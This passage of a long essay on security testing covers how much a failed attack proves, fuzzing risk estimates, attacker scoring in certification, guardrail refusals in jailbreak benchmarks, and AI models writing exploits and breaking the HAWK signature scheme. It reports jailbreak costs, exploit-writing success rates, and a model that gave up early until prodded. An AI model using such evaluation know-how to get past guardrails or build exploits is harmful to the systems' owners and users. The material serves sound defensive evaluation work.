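| 0.1% | 59% | 0.38 bits | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.04 bits | 46,049 |
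| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.004 bits | 460,514 |

At a harm rate of 1%, the clean result is stronger evidence than the failed campaign. Kaur argues from this that critics who dismiss such benchmarks go too far. She adds that a clean result at this rate outweighs a single harmful answer, by 3.78 bits to 2.77, but both results favour the acceptable model. A single harmful answer does so because the unsafe model would give about five in 520 on average, and the acceptable one between two and three.

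Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds under a fixed testing budget. If a tester can run 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. She doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare, since nobody has good figures for the worst ones. For any that are, she recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of adding prompts.

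The evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, release makes sense once the odds that the model is unsafe fall to 1/L. With L = 100 and even odds at the start, the tester needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, or 92,097 at 0.01%. Three failed campaigns like the one in the first row would also be enough if they were independent, since their combined ratio would be (1/9)³ = 1/729.

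### When each try depends on the last

An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent, because each one builds on the replies to earlier ones. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes. To run a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

Campaigns may not be independent even if each one starts afresh. Suppose an attacker breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. If the outcomes are independent, five failed campaigns give 15.85 bits of evidence that the system is sound. But if the attacker always breaks the same 90% and the same 10%, later campaigns only repeat the first result, and five failures give the same 3.17 bits as one.

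Counting a non-adaptive attacker's tries separately can also mislead. In the control experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker without memory failed all 540 tries. Treating those failures as independent gives an upper bound on its success rate of about 0.6% per try, or 8% per 15-try battle. But the attacker with memory won 36% of its battles.

Software testing researchers have studied this problem in fuzzing, where they define residual risk as the chance that the next input triggers a bug after a campaign that found none. In a 2018 paper, Böhme borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. The tester records which parts of the program each input runs and counts the parts that only one input has reached. If there are f of these after n inputs, the chance that the next input reaches something new is about f/n. With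 20 such parts after 100,000 inputs, that chance is about 0.02%. If triggering a bug counts as new behaviour, the chance of finding one can't be higher than that.

This estimate assumes that every input comes from the same random process. Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and alter them further, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimates made for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially understate the risk for these tools. An engineer who relied on such an estimate might stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

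Ignoring dependence can also make the risk look too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program in which one unusual input reaches about a thousand new parts at once. The usual formula counts each part separately, and after 100 inputs its estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's method counts the inputs that reached at least one such part, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. In tests on real programs, a tester who waited for the usual estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted seven times as much time as one using the new method.

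### Can anyone observe that a system is secure?

These calculations all apply to a specified attacker. Herley asks what observation can establish about security in general, and his answer depends on the kind of claim. If the claim is that a measure is sufficient, such as "Forty random characters are enough to stop anyone guessing a password", one guessed password of that kind would refute it. If the claim is that a measure is necessary, such as "A password must be longer than six characters to be secure", refuting it would require a password of six characters or fewer that is known to be secure, and no observation can show that a password is secure.

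Herley concludes that new evidence can add measures to the list of requirements but never remove one. Some lists become impossible to follow. For example, using a different password for each account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from exposing another. If people treat it as necessary, however, a calculation he cites shows that someone with 100 random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

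Formal proofs don't avoid the problem, because some of their assumptions can't be refuted. A successful attack can refute the assumption that attackers can't solve some mathematical problem, but no observation can refute the assumption that they can read the stolen password file. Claims that a measure merely improves security are also hard to refute, because the measure, like a lifeboat, may make no difference until something goes wrong. Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. Attack testers can similarly name the attacker, the budget and the highest success rate they expect, so that further tests could prove them wrong.

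Some philosophers of science would reject the standard. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, extended the criticism to all security research, including its reliance on unfalsifiable claims. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reply that this criticism depends on Karl Popper's view of science, which philosophers have largely abandoned. A refutation is decisive only for claims with a strict logical form, and many useful claims in biology and sociology don't have one. Spring, Moore and Pym would judge a security claim by how well several kinds of evidence support it, including experiments, case studies and explanations of how an attack works.

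That is a fair objection to treating falsifiability as the test of good science, but it is weaker against Herley's 2016 argument, in which he takes no side on that question. A case study cannot show that an account will be safe tomorrow either. But the likelihood ratio supports Spring and colleagues on one point, since a failed attack can make weakness less probable without ruling it out.

In his 2024 reply, Böhme accepts that any sufficiently large system probably has exploitable flaws. He cites a hacking contest at which one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, despite decades of work on defences. Böhme proposes using each break to improve both the system and the way it is tested. Developers would fix the flaw, work out why their tests missed it, repair the tests and look for the next flaw. The tests would always miss some flaws, but they could keep improving.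 On this view, a failed attack never proves a system secure, but it is stronger evidence after each repair to the tests.

*STADS* (2018), Böhme's earlier work on fuzzing, went further and argued that testing can show that bugs are absent "with a certain likelihood". The estimate supports a narrower claim, that the next input from the same process is unlikely to reveal a bug. A flaw that one random input in 10^20 would trigger barely affects that probability, but an attacker who finds it by reading the code can use it every time.

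## When is the strongest attacker the wrong test?

The strongest attacker gives the strictest test, but testers don't always need the strictest test. People test defences to guarantee worst-case performance, to predict how much damage real attackers will do, or to choose between products. An attacker that suits one of these purposes can give misleading results for another.

### Guarantees, forecasts and comparisons

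A guarantee has to cover every attack that the threat model permits. The designer of a cipher can't know who will attack it over the next twenty years, so testers should use the strongest attacker they have and give it the cipher's design.

A forecast depends on who actually attacks. Suppose attackers of type i make nᵢ attempts a month, a share sᵢ of those attempts succeed, and each success costs cᵢ. The expected monthly loss is the sum of

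nᵢ × sᵢ × cᵢ

over all the types. A brilliant attacker who turns up once a decade adds little to this sum unless the damage is enormous. To estimate each sᵢ, the tester needs attacks like the ones that type of attacker makes.

If an attacker breaks every defence in a comparison, the result doesn't show which one to buy. The tester can reduce the attacker's budget until the defences' scores differ, or record how many attempts each defence withstood.

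For their comparison, Ngo and colleagues gave their attacks on graph networks access to the training data and labels, but not the target's parameters. They prepared each method on the same stand-in model whatever the target, because a real attacker may not know which classifier is in use. The comparison is therefore fair under one set of rules, but a stronger attacker could still reverse the ranking, as happened with the two training methods that Shah and colleagues compared. It is safer to rank defences against attackers of several strengths.

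### What real attackers have been seen doing

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give adversarial machine learning low priority. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found low-effort tricks that attackers had known for decades.

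Gradients would also be of limited use against a system with many parts. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, whose four layers mix machine learning with other methods. The top layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The system doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer may never learn which attempt it caught or why.

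Research papers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last of the top four. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

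The phishing data can't show that real attackers never use gradients, because it covers only pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would be missing. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this limit when they answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The same data shows that a gradient attack isn't necessarily the hardest test. Most of the pages were new to the detector, not slight alterations of familiar ones. A classifier could withstand every small change to every page in its test set and still miss these new pages. Real losses can therefore exceed the worst case under a narrow threat model.

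*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients, and it isn't designed to answer their queries. The measurements it uses also constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field.

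*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks and gives three reasons to discount them: the attack would not have served a real attacker's aims, ordinary security measures would largely have prevented it, or academics carried it out without malice. The last reason is relevant to predicting whether attacks will happen, but it doesn't help guarantee that a system is secure, because an attack by academics still shows that it is possible.

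### A cheap filter that fails the strong test

Suppose a company faces 10,000 attacks a month, of which 9,900 copy published attacks and 100 are tailored to the company's system. It can buy a cheap filter that recognises most copied attacks but no tailored ones, or a retrained model that stops half of each kind.

| | Copied attacks that succeed | Tailored attacks that succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
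| Cheap filter | 495 (5%) | 100 (100%) | 595 |
| Retrained model | 4,950 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 5,000 |

A test with only tailored attacks gives the filter the worst possible score, yet the filter would let through about an eighth as many attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues argue more generally that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are worth having, because such attackers are more common.

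The filter's advantage depends on all successful attacks doing about the same damage and on attackers not responding to the filter. If a tailored attack does more than 89 times as much damage as a copied one, the retrained model becomes the better choice. Even with equal damage, the filter would lose its advantage if about 4,640 of the 9,900 copiers, just under half, switched to tailored attacks. A company that uses such a forecast should keep checking what its attackers are doing.

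### Unequal standards for attacks and defences

In the position paper *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that researchers hold defences to a higher standard than attacks. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work on many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system slower or less useful. One of Zhang's examples is gradient inversion, which reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants send during shared training. These attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single training example, but researchers expect defences to work in broader, more realistic settings.

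Zhang argues that this discourages work on defences. The 16 review papers in the study cite 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. For the papers published at security conferences and in security journals, the ratio is 2.1 to 1.

The overall count is weak evidence because it depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, and one on certified robustness cites 19 and 162. Together, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, with duplicates included. The totals are nearly equal without the black-box review, at 615 and 558, but attack papers outnumber defence papers by almost two to one if the certified robustness review is left out instead. Zhang acknowledges that the figures reflect how reviewers select papers, and that areas with poorly understood threats may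 need more attack research.

Standards differ for attackers and developers partly because an attacker needs only one success to show a break. Developers can reduce the testing they need by claiming less. The claim "This filter stops 95% of copied attacks" needs testing only against copied attacks, and a tailored attack that gets past the filter doesn't refute it. Developers had made broader claims for many of the defences that failed the re-tests.

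### Why realistic attackers may not stay weak

The case for testing with realistic attackers depends on those attackers keeping their present limits. But a company's source code or model weights can leak, and Kerckhoffs expected the same of a military cipher's design. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence must also withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet.

Attackers can sometimes manage without access to a model's gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but assumes they could carry out much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best one. The SPSA attack also needs no access to the gradient.

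Automation also reduces the expertise needed to carry out an attack. Anyone with a copy of an attack program like those the AI agent wrote in *Claudini* can run it without being able to write one. An attack that takes too much work for most criminals today may become practical once somebody has done that work and shared it.

### Scoring an attacker in points

Certification schemes have to settle this dispute in practice because evaluators need to know when to stop attacking. Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying IT product security, fixes the attacker's level in advance. Its manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), scores the effort an attack requires, called its attack potential, on five factors.

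Suppose an expert needs three weeks to extract a secret from a device, using specialised measuring equipment, several dozen samples of the device, and design documents that the manufacturer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. The last column shows the score for the same attack after somebody has published instructions and leaked the documents.

| Factor | Possible points | Original attack | After publication |
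|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–19 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | 0–8 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0–11 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | 0–9 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | | 21 | 12 |

The manual divides the totals into levels: Basic (0–9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). The original attack totals 21 points, so it requires a High attacker. A product with this weakness can therefore pass a test against Moderate attackers, but it fails one against High attackers. The published version totals 12 points, so an Enhanced-Basic attacker can carry it out, and the product that passed at Moderate would now fail.

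The manual's example is a system protected by a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and users can't choose a simple sequence such as 4567. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after excluding the 14 simple sequences. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock. Finding the number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. The manual gives this attack a single point because a layman could do it with no special knowledge or equipment.

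These scores describe what an attack requires, not how likely anyone is to try it. The manual treats motivation as part of attack potential but gives it no points in the table, noting that a probability of attack is hard to derive from motivation. A certificate therefore guarantees resistance only up to a stated level of attack potential, and a buyer still has to judge who is likely to attack. The manual also says that the point values are "not mathematically proven", and that weaknesses that are hard to exploit separately may be easier to exploit together.

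Fixing the attacker's level also limits what evaluators look for. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators are not expected to test weaknesses that only an attacker above the assumed level could exploit. This controls the cost of an evaluation, but a pass provides little information about how the system would fare against stronger attackers.

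The European Union's version for smartcards scores the discovery of an attack separately from its later use. In a lecture, Thiebeauld (2015) rated a statistical attack that extracts an encryption key from a secure chip. Discovering the attack took an expert less than a month and required specialised equipment and critical knowledge of the design, which scored 17 points. Repeating it took a proficient person less than a day with specialised equipment, which scored 9 points. The total of 26 falls in the current scheme's Moderate band, but an attacker who already has the instructions only needs to do the part that scored 9.

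*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, assumes that the first attacker shares everything with later ones. It calls this a worst case, because rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. If the first attack reveals a master key common to every card, the scheme gives no points for repeating the attack.

### The attacker a nuclear plant must repel

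The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also fixes the attacker's level, but it doesn't let plant operators choose that level. Its design basis threats describe the attackers an operator must defend against "with high assurance". One covers radiological sabotage and another the theft or diversion of nuclear material. The NRC has included such descriptions in its regulations since 1979 and revises them when the threat changes.

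The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012) says that the description of the attackers includes their number, their training, and the weapons and tactics they could use, but that the details are classified. According to the Federal Register (2007), operators use the description to plan each site's defence. A 2007 revision covered attacks from land, water and the internet, but not from the air. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the revision also added attackers "willing to kill or be killed", to allow for suicide attacks.

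The NRC's *Threat Assessment* page calls the sabotage version a "reasonable hypothetical threat". That threat is neither the strongest force anyone can imagine nor a record of past attacks. Common Criteria publishes its scale, so a buyer can see what a Moderate rating covers. The NRC keeps the details of its threat secret, which makes it harder for attackers to work out what force would exceed a plant's defences but also prevents the public from checking whether the level is high enough. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight rules, so some security requirements may change too.

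### Refusals credited to the wrong component

Even a test with a well-chosen attacker may not show which part of a system stopped an attack. A guardrail is a filter in front of a language model. If it classifies a request as harmful, it returns a fixed refusal without passing the request to the model. Otherwise the model receives the request and may still refuse it. Papers usually report the combined result and credit it to the guardrail.

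In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026) counted the guardrail's refusals separately from the model's own. The guardrail always refused in the same words, so its refusals could be identified exactly, and judge error could affect only the count of the model's refusals. The table shows the results for a guardrail that reads only text, tested on two open-weight models with 100 harmful requests in each setting.

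| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% comes from a mistake in the test. A deployed guardrail receives only what the attacker sends, but the testing software also gave it the original request. The benchmark's standard code had a single prompt field and couldn't separate the attacker's message from the original request, so researchers who followed the code exactly repeated the mistake. For another defence, ECSO, the largest measured reduction in attack success fell from 63 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 3 when the researchers corrected the test.

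A stronger attack would not expose this mistake, because the guardrail in the faulty test reads the original request, however well the attacker disguises it.

When requests were placed in images, one model's own refusals hid most of the difference between two guardrails. The system refused all 100 requests with a guardrail that could read images and 91 with one that could read only text. The first guardrail blocked 99 of the requests. The second blocked none because it never received the images, so all 91 refusals came from the model. On Pixtral 12B, a model that answers many such requests, the attack success rate was 60% with no guardrail, 2% with the guardrail that reads images, and 59% and 61% with two that read only text.

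The guardrail's share of refusals doesn't measure how much safety it adds, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. To measure the added safety, testers need to run the same attacks with and without the guardrail. As Zhang, Guan and colleagues point out, a system can be safe even if its guardrail contributes nothing. But a developer who relied on those 91 refusals and moved the text-only guardrail to a model like Pixtral would have almost no protection against requests in images.

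## How long does a passed test stay valid as attackers improve?

An unchanged defence can pass a test one month and fail it the next because a better attacker has appeared. The first test showed only that the attackers available at the time failed to exploit a weakness that was already there.

One Anthropic result of this kind quickly became outdated. The company had its model Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs on web pages, into working exploits. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced working exploits 181 times. The month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

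### Key sizes follow the best known attack

Cryptographers allow for better attacks when they choose key sizes. A scheme has b bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^b steps. If that attack takes 2^(cn) steps on a key of size n, a designer who wants b bits chooses n = b/c. With c = 1/4, for example, 128 bits of security requires n = 512. If someone finds an attack that takes only 2^(cn/2) steps, the same key gives 64 bits, and the designer has to double n to get back to 128. Faster computers matter much less, since a machine a thousand times faster removes only about ten bits.

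HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. In its specification, Bos, Bronchain and colleagues set its security levels by estimating its strength from a model of the known attacks, backed by experiments. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest step between two points of a lattice becomes exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. Straznickas and Weis, who published an attack on HAWK, report that the best earlier method had to solve this problem in 211, 452 or 940 dimensions, depending on the key size.

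### HAWK, May to July 2026

The US standards agency NIST asked for new signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK was one of the entries. On 14 May 2026, after an 18-month second round of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) included HAWK.

Anthropic published an attack on 28 July, 75 days later. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher, who was not an expert on lattices, worked with several copies of Mythos Preview and mostly gave advice on organising the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One copy of the model had dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work, so a test with a single copy might have missed the attack.

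The attack uses a hidden symmetry of HAWK's lattice to move the search into a smaller lattice. According to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), the new search has n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n is the number in the HAWK version's name.

| Version | Dimensions, earlier attack | Dimensions, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 |

The expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256 fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. But HAWK-1024 now offers only slightly more security than its designers had calculated for HAWK-512, so Anthropic says keys would have to double in size.

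The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They had known about the attack since June, and *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that they withdrew voluntarily after reviewing the results. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK can still be used securely but would then be too inefficient to compete.

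The figures of 60 hours and $100,000 cover only the last step of a longer effort. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients. A person reached similar results later the same week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped. The AI model probably made the break happen sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

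The same model made less progress against AES, a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 and that researchers have attacked ever since. For a similar sum, Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven of AES-128's ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 texts of the attacker's choosing, and it doesn't work on the full cipher. HAWK is much newer, since its designers first published it in 2022. How long a passed test stays valid seems to depend less on the test's date than on how much serious effort had already gone into attacking the system.

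The AES work also shows that a model's name is not enough to identify an attacker. In the first runs, Mythos Preview barely tried and reported that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress after a researcher told it that models tend to give up because they assume the task is impossible. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure for a model that later succeeded.

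### How strong are AI attackers?

If AI models do the attacking, a reader needs to know how good they were on the date of the test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having AI agents attack defences for image classifiers. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of the real ones.

The exercises came from a self-study course whose developers had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse, while the real defences were in researchers' original code. In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues tracked the agents through four stages to see where they got stuck. The best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained a gradient from 22. It carried out a one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11,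 just over a fifth of the total.

Most of the failures therefore came before the attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Old code doesn't make a classifier more robust, so these defences passed for a reason that will disappear as agents get better at programming.

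Attackers that perform similarly on exercises can also differ much more on real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke 75% and 79% of the exercises, but 13% and 30% of the real defences. In the March version, the attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, compared with the $100,000 spent on HAWK. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 37% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

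*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tests attacks on ordinary software, using 898 real vulnerabilities in widely used programs, the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and the Linux kernel. For each one, an agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had to write an exploit that would run unauthorised code. With the target software's standard protections switched off and two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). The models' developers had removed the usual safeguards for these tests. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

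The researchers then switched on the standard protections, such as placing code at unpredictable memory addresses, and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The protections, some of them decades old, stopped most of the exploits, but a developer can no longer assume they will stop an automated attacker.

The two-hour limit also affected the results, as GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks. In a longer trial, Mythos Preview was still adding successes after six hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes. Across all runs, the researchers exploited 239 of the vulnerabilities, 82 more than the best model exploited in two hours.

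OpenAI has since reported higher scores for its own models. The table combines the original result with figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* and Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

| Attacker | Who ran the test | *ExploitGym* score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, two-hour limit | Wang and colleagues | 13.4% |
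| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 25.95% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no time limit | OpenAI | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no time limit | OpenAI | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 48.5% |

The success rate in the fifth row is triple that in the first, but more than 12 of the 29 percentage points between them are the difference between two tests of the same model, GPT-5.5. Extra time may explain part of that difference. OpenAI's own figures show a smaller rise, from about 26% for GPT-5.5 to about 42% for GPT-6 Astra, which is still large for models released within months of each other.

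### What to report with a passed test

A test result is easier to interpret later if the report gives the date and the attacker's budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI on 29 July 2026, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000, but they broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. "No universal jailbreak below $14,000 as of July 2026" is much more useful than "secure" because a later tester can check it and a reader can see how it might stop being true. For example, if attacks became ten times cheaper, the same effort would cost $1,400.

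For an AI attacker, the report should also give the model's version, its instructions and tools, the time limit, the number of attempts, and whether its safeguards were on. The AES runs and the two GPT-5.5 scores show how much these details can matter.

Publishing a defence lets other people look for attacks that its developers missed. HAWK's public specification allowed outsiders to weaken it before anyone had deployed it. NIST's earlier competition for quantum-resistant schemes also made its candidates public, and one of them, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. A company that can't release its model could give outside testers access to a frozen version.

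The report should also say what would prompt a new test:

- Somebody weakens an assumption behind the defence, even if the defence itself still stands.
- A much stronger attacker becomes available, or an existing attack becomes much cheaper.
- Somebody leaks the design or publishes a tool that automates the attack.
- The developers change the defence or the system it protects.

HAWK had several warnings of the first kind. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that broke one of its original assumptions, and the designers amended the assumption to exclude that symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, found support for the amended version but added that their work "opens up a new attack avenue" involving symmetries. The July 2026 attack used that approach. NIST had also asked for more analysis. Its report, quoted by John Preuß Mattsson in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*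 (2026), named HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge.

An announced attack is a reason to test again, but it may be wrong. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues conjectured that a different attack would break HAWK far more efficiently than any known method, but said they had not confirmed its assumptions. Saarinen implemented much of the attack in two days with help from AI models. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a toy size of n = 8 and in none of 51 at n = 16, and he concluded that the attack would not scale as claimed. Checking an attack can also take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview found its AES attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

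### Keeping an old attacker for comparison

Testing every new defence with the newest attacker keeps the results current but makes them hard to compare over time. Suppose a defence built in 2025 let through 10% of attacks in that year's test, and one built in 2026 let through 25% in the 2026 test. The higher figure could reflect a weaker defence or a stronger attacker. The table shows what testers might find if they ran both attackers on both defences.

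| | 2025 defence | 2026 defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 attacker | 10% | 4% |
| 2026 attacker | 60% | 25% |

The newer defence is better against either attacker, and the published score rose entirely because attacks improved. Testers can find this out only if they have kept the old attacker or the old defence working.

The same method works for measuring attackers. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular ran the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber, a benchmark of attacks on real systems. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, the top category. Because the challenges were identical, changes in the benchmark can't explain the gains. But both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are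 not a reliable scale of difficulty.

A fixed benchmark eventually becomes too easy. Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 at developing exploits was hard to see at first, because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks then in use. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, one of the harder tests that revealed the gap. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models beat the most difficult simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. *Claudini* says that some benchmarks also lose their meaning once AI agents can optimise against them directly.

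When testers replace a benchmark, they can compare the two versions by running an older attacker on both. OpenAI built a new *ExploitBench* from 20 browser flaws dating from June to August 2026, partly because its models might have seen the older flaws in training. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped from 100% to 39%, which alone doesn't show whether the new test was harder for other models too. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% under looser limits, so the new test was harder for both. The models may no longer have benefited from having seen the flaws, or the new flaws may be harder to exploit. OpenAI says that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

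A reference attacker becomes less useful as a measure of security over time. Developers can train a defence to resist it, and two defences that look equally good against an old attacker may differ greatly against a new one. Testers should therefore use the reference to measure change and the strongest current attacker to judge whether a defence is good enough. The reference also has to stay the same, which is possible with a program or a downloaded model with fixed settings, but a company can alter or retire a model that it offers only online. Setting the attack budget in queries or computing steps is safer than setting it in money, because the same amount of money may buy a stronger attack next year.

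Old defences are also hard to preserve. Carlini, Rando and colleagues identified 211 papers with distinct defences and published code for their benchmark. They could reproduce only 46, even after spending several hours on each one that would not run. Most of the failures were due to outdated libraries and missing instructions. Wang and colleagues package each *ExploitGym* task in a container with the software it depends on, so that later testers can run it against new attackers.
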